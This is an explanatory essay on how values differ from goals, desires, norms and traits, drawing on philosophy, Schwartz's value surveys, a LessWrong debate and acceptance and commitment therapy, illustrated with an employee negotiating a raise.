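# Values as a category distinct from goals

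## Values, goals and the terms used to compare them

In ordinary speech, a value is something that a person or group considers important and tries to honour in practice, such as honesty, family or independence. A goal is an outcome that an agent aims to bring about and can reach or miss, such as buying a house. People switch easily between the two words, but while they can usually say what it would take to reach a goal, they find it harder to say what kind of thing a value is. Philosophers and social scientists have defined values in several ways. Until there is good reason to prefer one of these definitions, it is safest to use the word broadly, for anything that people would ordinarily say someone holds as a value. This usage is circular, but it identifies the cases that a theory of values has to explain.

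Suppose an employee who earns 48,000 a year meets with her manager to get a raise to 55,000. The new salary is her goal, and within a few weeks she will know whether she has reached it. She also cares how she conducts the conversation. She might want to be courageous and ask for the whole sum instead of the part she is sure of getting, or fair-minded and listen properly to the manager's account of the budget. Joe Edelman, who works on ways of interviewing people about their values, uses this case to show that a goal and a value can guide the same person through the same conversation. It appears in a footnote to *Values, Preferences, & Meaning*, part of the online textbook Values-Based Data Science & Design. Courage and fair-mindedness may differ in kind from the salary, or they may only be further things she is trying to achieve, so for now they are candidate values.

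### Goal, plan, desire, preference, norm, virtue

The employee probably has a plan as well. In *What the Hell are Values*, Edelman uses "plan" only for the specific actions someone intends to take, and "goal" for the outcome they want. Her plan might be to open with last year's sales, name the sum and then stop talking. Following it exactly wouldn't guarantee that she gets the money, and she might still get it if she forgot the plan in the first minute.

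A desire is a state of mind, and a person can have one without acting on it. The employee may have wanted her manager's job for years without ever aiming at it. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that on the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Someone who craves a mango but has none in the house and will not go out to the shop still wants a mango, though she has not made getting one her goal. Other theories of desire center on pleasure, on the way a thing appears good, or on the way it keeps drawing a person's attention, and on those theories too a person can want something without acting to get it.

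*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, whereas a desire needs only one object. If the employee would rather have 52,000 with Fridays free than 55,000 without, she has a preference between two packages. Logicians write *A* ≻ *B* for "*A* is preferred to *B*" and *A* ~ *B* for indifference between them, and they usually define the symbols so that if *A* ≻ *B*, then neither *B* ≻ *A* nor *A* ~ *B* holds. The notation doesn't record why anyone ranks *A* above *B*. The employee may want her Fridays for a sick parent and a colleague may want his for fishing, but their preferences would be written the same way. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by people's choices alone, with no reference to their minds, though most economists have not gone that far.

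Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) define norms as the social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community. Communities enforce these rules, often without writing them down. For example, there are norms about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk, and the employee's office may have one against telling colleagues what you earn. Her goal of 55,000 would survive if nobody else cared about it, but a norm would cease to exist if nobody expected or enforced it.

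People confuse norms with values partly because the same conduct can follow from either. The employee might hear her manager out because she thinks people ought to be treated that way, or because staff who interrupt get a bad reputation. Edelman argues that norms fall outside the sense of "value" that interests him because enforcement gives people a strategic reason to comply, and they comply for that reason. But the second claim does not follow from the first, since someone who grew up with a norm may keep following it where nobody could find out. The cases differ in the person's reason for acting, which cannot be determined from the rule alone.

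A virtue is an excellent trait of character. *Virtue Ethics* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, desire, choose and act in characteristic ways, and adds that the reasons matter as much as the conduct. Someone who deals honestly only because it is the best policy, or for fear of being found out, does not have the virtue of honesty. A single good act does not establish a virtue either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of a person who tells the truth to friends but consistently lies to parents and teachers, and whom we would be unlikely to call honest. So being brave on Tuesday afternoon does not by itself make the employee a brave person. She can also care a great deal about courage while having very little of it, which may be why she spent the weekend rehearsing. Holding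 a value may therefore take less than having a virtue, which requires having become a certain sort of person.

### What is valuable, what people believe valuable, what they value

"Fair-mindedness is a value" is ambiguous. It can mean that fair-mindedness is good, that a particular person believes it is good, or that this person actually cares about it and lives accordingly. Much confusion about values comes from mixing up these meanings.

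Whether fair-mindedness is good is a question about fair-mindedness itself, so the employee could be sincere and still mistaken about it. Philosophers call the study of which things are good, and how good they are, axiology. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* points out that the parallel is loose, because "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means something closer to "rightly desired". Some philosophers do explain goodness through attitudes, by saying that a good thing is one that it is correct or appropriate to desire. Even on that view, a survey of what people want would not settle what is good, because people may desire things that it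 is not correct to desire.

Philosophers have disputed whether valuing a thing differs from believing it valuable. Michael Smith held that the two are the same. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) argues against this with an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which a person judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable literature but has no emotional or practical investment in them. This need not be irrational, because valuing takes time and feeling, which are limited, while a person can in principle judge any number of things to be good.

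Kubala argues that people also sometimes value things they do not believe are valuable. The argument is directed against Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing something for its own sake, which combines four elements: a belief that the thing is good, a susceptibility to various emotions about it, a tendency to feel those emotions as merited, and a readiness to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. Kubala imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs and learning about the German players. When Germany loses the final, he is disappointed and sees nothing foolish in his disappointment. He would still say that following football is not a worthwhile pursuit, so he has every element on Scheffler's list except the belief that it is good.

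A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael values the shared excitement of the tournament, which he does think worthwhile, and not football. Kubala accepts that this may be so in some cases and suggests checking whether Rafael keeps watching once the tournament is over. A defender could also reply that Rafael implicitly believes football is good. Kubala answers that the only grounds for crediting him with that belief would be his feelings and behaviour, so these come first in the explanation. That seems right, but a defender could still insist that Rafael merely enjoys football, and that "valuing" should name something weightier. The disagreement is then at least partly about which use of the word is worth keeping.

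The case of the sagas is easier to accept, and it is enough to show why people's values are hard to find out. If the employee ticks "fairness" on a questionnaire, she may be reporting something she admires but does not pursue.

### Means, ends and parts

The employee wants 55,000 a year as a means to other things, which may in turn matter only for what they lead to. Money is the stock example of such a means. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, quotes Aristotle's argument that this chain of reasons has to stop. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and "our desire would be empty and vain". The argument shows at most that each chain stops somewhere, not that all chains stop in the same place.

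Someone can want a thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. To find out whether someone wants a thing *only* as a means, Kubala suggests asking whether they would give it up without any sense of loss if they could get its benefits another way. The employee might learn that a timid email would have got her the same 55,000. If she is simply relieved, her courage was only a means, and part of her plan. If she feels that she would have missed something by sending that email, part of what she wanted was to be brave.

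The distinction between means and ends does not match the one between goals and values, because some goals are ends. People want injustice to stop and their football team to succeed, and they want these things for their own sake. Both are goals, since they are outcomes that may or may not come about.

A third relation, that of part to whole, is easy to miss because we also describe it by saying that one thing is "for the sake of" another. Someone woken by a drunk in the street may hold back from shouting because they want to be civil. Holding back is itself an instance of civility, not a cause of civility later. Philosophers call the wish to hold back a realizer desire. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill makes a similar point about a larger whole, happiness. He writes that music and health are "a part of the end", not merely means to some collective thing called happiness. He thinks that things can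 also become parts of happiness over time. People first pursue virtue for the protection it brings and come to love it for itself, and the same happens with money when the wish to possess it becomes stronger than any wish to spend it.

Mill's version has a weak point, because in the same chapter he holds that nothing is good for human beings unless it is itself pleasurable or a means to pleasure. It is hard to see how a heap of coins or an honest answer could be a *piece* of a pleasure. The idea of parts and a whole works better when the whole is a life, which is how Ackrill (1980) reads Aristotle in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*. For Ackrill, *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", means something like the best possible life. The activities that make it up can be for its sake and still be ends in themselves, much as one might play a slow movement for its own sake and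 also as part of the sonata. Ackrill says that comfort and prosperity may be goals that action secures, but that *eudaimonia* is not a goal of that kind, since it is "a life, not the reward of a life".

Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between constitutive and instrumental values matters. *Value Theory* explains that "constitutive" values amount to something good in itself, while instrumental values lead to it. It calls both "instrumental", since the difference is unimportant for many purposes. The distinction matters much more in Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), because he defines values partly by the judgement that a way of attending is part of a good relationship or a good life, rather than a means to one.

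### Three open questions

Defining these terms does not settle what values are. "Values" may name one category that includes the employee's courage, a nation's freedom and a company's "customer focus", or it may equally cover several things that have little in common except that people approve of them.

If the word "values" turns out to be too broad, a narrower sense might still be useful. Edelman complains that a person's values seem far less concrete than their goals, plans or preferences, and he blames our vague idea of values. His proposal concerns what he calls, among other names, sources of meaning, which are ways of acting or attending that a person finds meaningful in themselves and counts as part of living well. He claims that people can specify these as clearly as they specify goals. A second question is whether anyone can pick out such a class of values and whether one person could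 then tell another what hers are as readily as the employee can say "55,000".

Edelman also holds that a moment is meaningful because the person is living by a source of meaning in it. On that view, if the employee asks bravely, is refused and leaves feeling that the conversation meant something, its meaning came from the asking. Someone else might say it came from what the money was for, or from the person she was asking on behalf of.

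## Whether "values" names one kind of thing

The employee's courage, a nation's freedom and a company's "customer focus" might all be called values for one of three reasons. They may be one kind of thing, as a ring and a coin can both be gold. They may form a family, as games do. Chess, tennis and patience seem to share no single feature that makes them all games, but each resembles some of the others. Or "values" may have unrelated meanings, as "bank" does when used of lenders and rivers, so that learning about one kind of value would tell us nothing about the others.

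If values are one kind of thing, they should share features that other states of mind lack, and they should help explain behaviour in much the same way whether the value is courage or wealth. Researchers should also be able to measure a difference between values and the things most like them, attitudes and personality traits. If values are a family of related things, their features would overlap, but no single feature would be common to all of them. If the word covers several unrelated things, findings about one sort of value should not carry over to another, and people who treat them as the same should make mistakes.

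### Conceptions, beliefs and goals

In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences how a person or group chooses among the available ways, means and ends of acting. The conception may be implicit, so people can have values they have never put into words. It must concern what is desirable, not merely what someone desires. A smoker can want a cigarette without valuing smoking. Bergmann (1998), who compared how social scientists study values and attitudes, credits Kluckhohn with the point that a value may be an end, like being rich, a means to an end, like working hard, or a general way of living, like individualism.

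In 1973, the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving or state of existence is preferable to its opposite. His survey listed 36 values, including both ways of behaving, such as honesty and logical thinking, and states of existence, such as salvation and world peace.

Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires psychologists use worldwide, reports wide agreement on five features of values in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). A value is a belief, it concerns desirable end states or modes of conduct, it holds across situations, it guides how people choose and judge, and it has a rank among the person's other values. Security and independence have all five features, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

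On the next page, Schwartz gives his own definition of values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". Values are now goals rather than beliefs, and the two differ, since someone could believe that security is desirable and do nothing to become secure. The definition also no longer mentions "modes of conduct", although they remain in the questionnaire, where people rate "honest", "helpful" and "forgiving" on the same scale as wealth and national security. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to the person's values) to 7 (of supreme importance as a guiding principle in their life).

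Schwartz's definition makes values a class of goals. This is awkward if a goal is something one can reach or miss, like the employee's 55,000, because being honest is not something she can finish. Schwartz could reply that by "goal" he means anything people strive for, including a way of acting. This makes the definition consistent with the questionnaire but leaves open whether every value can be redescribed as a goal in the ordinary sense.

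The three definitions agree fairly well on which things are values but disagree about what a value is. Under all three, the employee's fair-mindedness is a value. For Kluckhohn it is her conception of how one ought to treat people, for Rokeach her lasting belief that hearing someone out is better than not doing so, and for Schwartz a goal she brings to this meeting and many others.

### Complaints from within the field

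Social scientists have complained for decades that "values" is defined inconsistently. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell listed 76 overlapping concepts, including values and attitudes, under the heading of acquired behavioural dispositions, or learned tendencies to respond in certain ways. In her 2000 review of the values construct, Meg Rohan said that inconsistent definitions were epidemic in the field. Bergmann cites one count of nearly 200 definitions of "value" and another of 500 definitions of "attitude", and complains that both concepts have become so "stretchable" that researchers often do not know what they are talking about.

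The number of definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because two hundred authors may have described nearly the same list of examples in different words, as Kluckhohn, Rokeach and Schwartz more or less did. Campbell's list is more worrying because it suggests that researchers may have been giving different names to one disposition, or the same name to several, with no agreed way to tell.

Schwartz's best answer to such complaints is that values conflict with and support each other in a consistent pattern. He reasons that acting on one value often gets in the way of acting on another. Someone bent on personal success will have less time for people who need help, and someone devoted to inherited custom will tend to avoid novelty. Other pairs support each other, as success and social power do. If this is right, researchers can arrange values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side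 and conflicting ones opposite, and the circle should look much the same in every country. The 1994 paper draws on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students. *Basic Human Values* later reported evidence for the same structure in samples from 67 nations.

This is evidence that the items on the questionnaire form a system. If a person puts tradition near the top, we can make a decent guess about where they put excitement. But Schwartz chose the items because they seemed to express the motives in his theory, so his selection may have produced some of the order. To guard against this, he had local researchers in 18 countries add values they thought were missing, and the added items grouped with the existing types.

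Schwartz's circle of ten broad value types may not cover every value. He derives the types from the needs of the human body, of people who have to coordinate with each other, and of groups that have to survive. Inner harmony and meaning in life satisfy his formal definition of a value, but he doubts that they follow from any of these needs, and so doubts that every culture recognises them. Conflict between values also does not show that they are all one kind of thing, since things as different as sleep and paid work compete for the same hours.

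### Values, attitudes and traits

An attitude is a position towards a particular thing, such as a politician or a tax. Bergmann shows how the same subject can be studied as either an attitude or a value. To study attitudes towards individualism, a researcher might ask people whether they should be able to make important decisions without consulting others. To study individualism as a value, the researcher looks for a pattern across many such answers, for example that someone likes working alone, usually makes decisions alone and sees people as independent of their surroundings.

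Schwartz distinguishes values from attitudes in two ways. Values are abstract, while attitudes usually concern specific objects or situations, and people rank their values against each other in a way that they do not rank their attitudes. Because values are abstract, they can help explain specific attitudes. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave high priority to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and people who prioritized universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature) or pleasure tended to agree more.

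This kind of explanation works only if researchers measure the value separately from the attitude, as they did there. If they had inferred a person's traditionalism from the answer about gay people, they could not have used it to explain that answer. Bergmann adds that some attitudes cannot be traced to any value, especially when a person belongs to groups with conflicting expectations and has to work something out on the spot.

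Personality traits are harder to distinguish from values, because a trait and a value can have the same content. A kind person tends to act kindly, whereas a person who values kindness sees it as something to aim for. The two usually go together, though loosely. Some psychologists, including Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, regard values as surface expressions of traits, and traits do predict a person's later values better than values predict later traits.

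In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) compared how values and traits change over time. They surveyed an Australian consumer panel in 2017 and again in 2019. To measure values, they showed people 21 sets of five values and had them pick the most and least important in each set. To measure traits, they had people rate how well 60 statements described them. 2,875 adults completed the values survey in both years, and 2,424 completed the traits survey.

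An ordinary correlation gives one figure for how well the 2017 scores predict the 2019 scores across the whole sample. Lake and colleagues also calculated quantile correlations, which give a separate figure at chosen points of the distribution. At each point they fitted two lines, one predicting the later score from the earlier and the other the reverse, and took the geometric mean of the two slopes. This let them ask whether a value is steadier in people who care about it a great deal than in people who hardly care about it. Here are five of their twenty values and fifteen trait facets:

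| | Ordinary correlation | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: power over resources | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Value: tradition | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Value: caring for those close to one | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Trait: sociability | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Trait: responsibility | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Most of the values were more stable the more they mattered to people. Traits were about equally stable at every level, and usually a little less so at the extremes. Values looked much less stable than traits on ordinary correlations, averaging 0.55 against 0.75, but at the 80th percentile they were about as stable, at 0.77 against 0.74. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more on the values they care about most and that each such act strengthens the value, while values that matter little give way to circumstances.

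The result has some weaknesses. Fewer than two in five of the people who took the first values survey also took part in the third wave, and those who stayed were older. More seriously, people chose between values but rated traits one at a time, so the contrast may partly reflect the difference in method. The scoring could also make the correlations rise by itself, because it stretches the upper half of the scale. Each value's score is the square root of a ratio and runs from 0.25 to 4, with a value picked equally often as most and least important scoring 1. Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern in a further analysis that included ordinary rating scales, which is evidence that the result is not purely an artefact, but they call for replication with other measures.

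If the difference is real, it is evidence against the view that a value is a trait under another name, although McCrae and Costa could still say that an expression of a trait need not change in the same way as the trait. It is weaker evidence about whether values are all alike. The two values about caring for people close to oneself followed the pattern of traits, and the two security values were irregular. Lake and colleagues think that people may act on these four because everyone expects it, whatever their private priorities. If so, the questionnaire measured norms as well as values, as one would expect if values are a family of related things without a sharp boundary.

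### A patchwork in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists should keep social and ethical values out of their reasoning. In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf (2024) contend that these philosophers have often been discussing different things. They find four concepts of value in the debate. Some philosophers mean criteria for choosing, such as accuracy and simplicity, which Thomas Kuhn said scientists use to judge theories. Others mean anything besides evidence that causes scientists to think as they do, which can include ambition and prejudice. A third group means beliefs or attitudes about what is desirable, and a fourth means the desirable things themselves, such as public health.

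Their example is the assessment of chemicals. A toxicologist deciding whether a compound is safe may once have consulted for its manufacturer, and this may colour her reading of the data without her noticing. If that influence is a "value", it is one in the causal sense, and the sensible response is to balance her with colleagues who have other ties or, in a bad case, to keep her off the panel. She must also decide how much evidence to demand before calling the compound harmful. If she demands too much, people may be poisoned while she waits, and if she demands too little, regulators may ban something useful. The values here are ethical beliefs about which mistakes are worse. They can't be removed, so the question is who should choose them and by what procedure. She may also have to choose between a slow test and a quick one that is easy to use. Speed is then a criterion, which she can justify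 by showing that it helps regulators do their job.

Using the single label "values" for different considerations hides the fact that they call for different treatment. Someone could want toxicologists to weigh the harm their errors might do to people and also want to eliminate the influence of old clients. That person should answer both yes and no when asked whether science should be free of values. Elliott and Korf conclude that writing on values in science is a patchwork of related discussions. In a footnote, they cite a case from the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar in which a company has an interest in polluting a river and the pollution would harm the people living along it. A regulator who calls both the company's interest and the residents' concerns "values" may weigh them as if they had equal standing.

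Confusing the senses does lead to mistakes, as the "bank" hypothesis predicts, but three of the four concepts are more closely related than the two meanings of "bank". If the toxicologist believes that public health is desirable, then public health is the thing she believes desirable, and speed may be a criterion she adopts for its sake. "Belief" is ambiguous in a similar way, since it can mean either someone's believing something or the thing they believe, and we do not usually conclude that there is no such thing as belief. The causal sense is different, because nobody, including the toxicologist, need think it desirable that an old consulting fee should sway her. Elliott and Korf acknowledge that some people would refuse to call such influences values at all, but they prefer to keep the category broad because philosophers of science have different jobs to do. They also limit their claim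 to the literature on science.

### Wentworth on values and goodness

In November 2025, a dispute on the online forum LessWrong concerned a different ambiguity. John Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, argues that what people value and what they call good are different things that overlap. He acknowledges that nobody knows what human values are, or whether they are a single thing. But he thinks that if the term refers to anything, it refers to whatever drives us and seems, from the inside, worth pursuing. We can look for it by imagining things and noticing which of them feel "yummy" and arouse longing. His own list includes a great night of dancing, certain dishes at certain restaurants, and a working mathematical theory of the insides of minds.

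Goodness, in Wentworth's usage, instead comes from what parents, teachers, clergy and films teach us, such as not to steal, to share our toys and to stop picking our noses. Some of these lessons make it easier for everyone to get what they want. Others spread because some people are easily disgusted, or because obedient children are less trouble. Lessons that spread for these reasons need not match what anyone longs for, and people have little control over their longings. Wentworth's main example is a gay man in a society that condemns his attraction to men. The condemnation rarely removes the attraction, and it may add shame and loneliness.

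johnswentworth thinks much of conventional morality is worth keeping because it serves a person's own values in the long run. He does not advise people to do whatever they feel like. He imagines an Albert who throws out everything he has learned about goodness and ends up broke, in prison or shut out by people who no longer trust him. His follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), argues that a person can keep the useful parts of conventional morality without most of the rest.

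Steven Byrnes replied that most people would call Wentworth's "values" desires. He also thought that Wentworth had left out norms that people have made their own. For example, a twelve-year-old may be thrilled by the thought of a crop top with giant sweatpants. She got the idea from older girls and celebrities, but the thrill is real. Wentworth accepted this. The outfit is one of her values if she longs for the outfit itself, wherever she got the idea, but if she longs to be liked, then the value is being liked.

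Two other replies are stronger objections to the definition. One commenter's considered values include helping sick friends, but the thought of buying a friend's groceries and driving them over arouses no longing and is mostly annoying. Another compares the gay man with a heroin addict. Both live among people who disapprove, and both feel a strong pull, so on Wentworth's account their situations are the same. The commenter thinks they obviously differ, because the addict is right that he does not want to want heroin, while the gay man who hates himself is wrong about what he wants to want. Wentworth could insist that heroin has become one of the addict's values, and elsewhere in the discussion he does say that drugs can overwrite a person's values, but few people would use the word that way.

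The two cases show that a person can value something without longing for it, as with the friend's groceries, and can long for something without having what most people would call a value, as with heroin. This is better evidence that "values" names two things than any tally of definitions, because in each case the same person has a value in one sense of the word but not in the other.

Another objection concerned whether a sadist who enjoys torturing animals, but has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong, must follow his values. Wentworth answered that the sadist would still have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. He added that if practically all humans enjoyed such torture, they should, by their own values, do a lot of it. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the argument, but whether it is one depends on what "goodness" means. Wentworth uses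 the word for what people say one should value. He may well be right that this differs from what people do value, but that difference doesn't establish whether torturing animals is good.

### Should we drop the word?

The sceptic's boldest claim is that values are not a natural kind. A natural kind, such as gold, is a grouping that reflects how the world is really divided up, so that studying some members teaches us about the rest. A man might say that his family comes first, stay at the office until nine most nights, and describe an ideal world as one in which nobody has to work. A sceptic will say that his words, choices and daydreams come from separate processes, perhaps serving different purposes, and that it is a mistake to look behind them for "his values". Alternatively, he may have a definite set of values that all three measure poorly. Early thermometers also disagreed with each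 other, but instrument-makers got them to agree, which nobody has yet done for what people say, choose and imagine.

Some sceptics would rather talk about "priorities". The word is plain and captures the ranking in Schwartz's account, but it is too broad, because filing a tax return can be someone's top priority in the last week of January without being among their values. Calling something a priority, like calling it a preference, also doesn't explain why it comes before something else.

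*Don't use the phrase "human values"*, also from the LessWrong debate, asks writers to say whose preferences they mean, and whether they mean present preferences or those people would have after reflection. It asks writers who mean what is morally good to say that instead. This is good advice for anyone tempted to go from "most people want this" to "this ought to happen". It helps less with the employee, who prefers asking bravely to asking timidly. "Preference" leaves out why that matters to her, and "moral goodness" may be too grand for a salary negotiation.

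One commenter on that post defends the vagueness. In discussions of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, newcomers tend to immediately argue about what those aims should be. The commenter uses "values" to put off that argument, and more generally as a placeholder for something that nobody can yet describe well. The original poster objected that readers won't know this. Another difficulty is that a placeholder may stand for more than one thing, as "jade" did for centuries before chemists showed that the name covered two minerals.

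Even so, the jade trade did not collapse, which suggests that a word can have many meanings and still name a coherent category. A concept can be useful without being a natural kind. "Weed" groups plants that have little in common botanically, but gardeners need the word and mostly agree on how to apply it. An ambiguous word can also have one exact sense. Holding a heavy suitcase still for ten minutes is hard work in the everyday sense, but it is no work at all in physics, where "work" means force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force.

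Physicists had to define the exact sense and show that it was useful. For "values" in the broad sense, the family hypothesis fits best. People think some things desirable and let those things guide them, and around this core are norms, longings and causal influences that resemble it in some respect. Schwartz's narrower sense handles the hard cases quite well. Someone who reluctantly takes groceries to a sick friend can still rate "helpful" as a guiding principle in their life, and an addict who hates the habit would not rate heroin as one. But the rating lacks detail. We can't tell from a score of 6 for "helpful" whether the person, at the friend's door, would look for signs of what the friend needs or for a polite moment to leave.

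## How having a value differs from having a goal

If Schwartz is right that values are a class of goals, someone who rates "helpful" a 6 has a broad and lasting goal. Edelman disagrees, and so do the psychologists who developed a form of psychotherapy that asks clients to identify their values. Between them, they propose three differences: a person can complete a goal but not a value; a goal is an outcome, while a value is a way of acting; and a goal calls for a plan, while a value guides people when they improvise. The hard cases are those where only some of these differences hold.

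### The cyclist

Edelman describes a regular cyclist who is usually lost in thought as he rides. One day he tries noticing how the wind feels on his skin, and he likes it. He decides he wants to ride this way because it seems better, not for any further benefit. In Edelman's terms, he has acquired the value of being sensual while biking.

The cyclist could also set himself a goal, such as attending mainly to his sensations on every ride this week. Edelman calls this an extra step, which the cyclist might never take. If he sets the goal and then spends all of Wednesday's ride worrying about work, he has missed it and can't make up for it later, but he still has the value and can act on it on his next ride. The goal lapses on Sunday night whether or not he reached it, and on Monday he still wants to ride that way. Someone could also have the goal without the value. If a friend bet him twenty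 pounds that he couldn't keep his mind on his senses for a week, he might win the money and happily go back to daydreaming.

So having the value is not the same as having *that* goal. It could still be the same as having another goal with no deadline, such as attending to the wind on every ride for the rest of his life.

Edelman's example of improvisation is a chat with a best friend. Neither person has an aim for the conversation, but one of them may want to be honest, or to keep things light. If the other asks whether her new boyfriend made a good impression, the wish to be honest comes to mind and affects the answer. The person answering couldn't have planned what to say, because they didn't know the question was coming.

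### Activities that never finish

In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) makes the first difference more exact by sorting activities according to whether they aim at an end point. A telic activity (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) is finished when it reaches that point, as with walking home, writing an essay, buying a house or earning a promotion. An atelic activity has no such point. Someone who goes for a walk with no destination will eventually stop, but will not have completed anything. Spending time with friends and living a decent life are also atelic.

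Setiya thinks Aristotle may have had this contrast in mind in a difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*. Aristotle points out that if you are learning something, you have not yet learned it, but if you are seeing something, you have already seen it. Similarly, the employee has not yet got 55,000 while she is negotiating for it, but if she is being fair-minded towards her manager, she has already been fair-minded, whatever the result of the negotiation.

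An activity can be telic, or aimed at an endpoint, even if nobody could ever finish it. Setiya's examples include listing all the prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. A goal therefore does not become a value just because it is impossible to achieve.

Setiya draws the distinction to explain why people who have got what they wanted can still feel, in middle age, that their lives are empty. Someone who cares mostly about projects tries to finish each one, and so to remove it from their life, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya says that some of the things a person regards as "sources of meaning" should be atelic, and lists reading, walking, parenting and time with friends. Setiya uses "sources of meaning" more loosely than Edelman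 does, to cover whole activities and not only ways of going about them.

Setiya's distinction and Edelman's do not quite match. Scrolling through a phone has no end point, but hardly anyone would count it among their values. People can also live by a value during a telic activity. Asking for a raise is over once the manager has answered, but an employee can do it bravely. Her bravery is the way she asks, not a further stage she reaches after naming the sum.

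Some goals have no end point either. A man who has been sober for thirty years can still fail to stay sober, but he can never finish doing it. Most people would call staying sober a goal anyway. Setiya mentions a similar case in a footnote. The philosopher Sebastian Rödl counts health as an "infinite end", one that is not used up when someone achieves it, and Setiya replies that health is a state, not an activity.

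Sobriety is also a state, which is a better reason for calling it a goal. The man could spend a year sober resentfully, on medication, or working on a ship with no alcohol aboard, and he would be equally sober in each case. If he wanted to stop hiding from bad news, working on the ship would not accomplish that. He may well want both. He might stay sober partly to be clear-headed and attentive when his daughter visits, but attentiveness is a way of acting, which sobriety does not guarantee.

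### A compass direction

Acceptance and commitment therapy, or ACT, is a form of behaviour therapy that teaches people to make room for painful thoughts and feelings, instead of fighting them, and to get on with what matters to them. It therefore needs an account of what matters. The short version, in ACBS's *The Six Core Processes of ACT*, is that a value is a quality that someone chooses to give to what they do, and that it "can never be obtained as an object". (ACBS is the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, the therapy's professional society.)

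Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012), in *Psychological Flexibility as a Unified Model of Human Functioning*, give a longer definition and explain each phrase. Values are freely chosen, meaning that people hold them as their own and not to please their parents or escape guilt. People construct them in words rather than finding them ready-made inside themselves. Values concern patterns of activity that continue and change over time. When people act on a value, the main reinforcers (consequences that strengthen a behaviour) lie in the activity itself.

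One example is a man who chooses to be a loving father. He tells stories, wipes noses and comforts a child with a skinned knee, and he finds the reward in doing these things, not in some later result. He never finishes being a loving father, and if he became bedridden, he would have to love his children in other ways.

Therapists explain the difference to clients by comparing a value to a compass direction. Carlile, Link and colleagues write that a person can travel west forever, and that goals are landmarks they pass along the way. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Health Behavior Change* gives the example of someone who values "investing in family life" and might hold a family film night on Friday as part of that. By Saturday the film night is over, but the person can keep investing in family life. The comparison is also encouraging, because someone who turns west is travelling west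 from the first step, however late they start.

Jenna LeJeune, a psychologist whom the training company Praxis interviewed in *Values + Truffle Hunting in Sessions*, uses north instead, which works less well because anyone who keeps going north eventually reaches the pole.

At least one of the values that acceptance and commitment therapy gives as an example could be achieved, as a goal can. Hayes and colleagues say that a person may value gender equity and work towards it without ever seeing it. But gender equity is a condition of society, and the work would be finished if it came about. The example fits the therapy's longer definition of values, which describes them as "consequences" of what people do, but not the shorter one, which makes them qualities of action. A therapist could reply that the client's value is *working for* equity, or treating men and women as equals, and that equity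 itself is a goal. That may be true of some clients, but most campaigners would presumably rather have equity than go on working for it.

The distinction has a practical purpose in the therapy. ACBS's *ACT Book Summary* explains that people who live for their goals spend most of their time lacking what they want. It recounts a metaphor about a skier whose stated goal is to get down to the lodge. If someone flew her there by helicopter, she would be angry, even though she would have reached that goal.

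One teenager with severe test anxiety, quoted in *Adolescents’ experiences of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression*, concluded that getting into a good high school was perhaps "not the end", and that the meaning he sought was in being a hard worker. An examiner can keep him out of the school but can't stop him from working hard, so focusing on the work gives him less to fear. He may also be consoling himself in advance, and he presumably still wants the place.

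### Wealth, peace and a life's work

The helicopter example suggests a test for the second difference, which is to ask whether the person would have what they wanted if the outcome came about without their doing anything.

Maximising wealth is an unusual goal because no sum counts as reaching it. On the first difference alone, it would look as much like a value as honesty does. It is still a goal, because someone pursuing it who inherits a fortune from an unknown aunt has more of exactly what they were after. They can also measure their progress to the penny. A trader who felt cheated by the inheritance because he had wanted to outwit the market would be a different case, since he values shrewdness and has been using money to measure it.

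World peace is on Rokeach's list of values, but by the same test it is a goal. A peace campaigner would have what she wanted if every war ended tomorrow for reasons that had nothing to do with her. If she were disappointed, we would wonder whether she had really been campaigning for peace. Peace also has an end point, and if Setiya is right about the primes, it does not matter how far off that point is.

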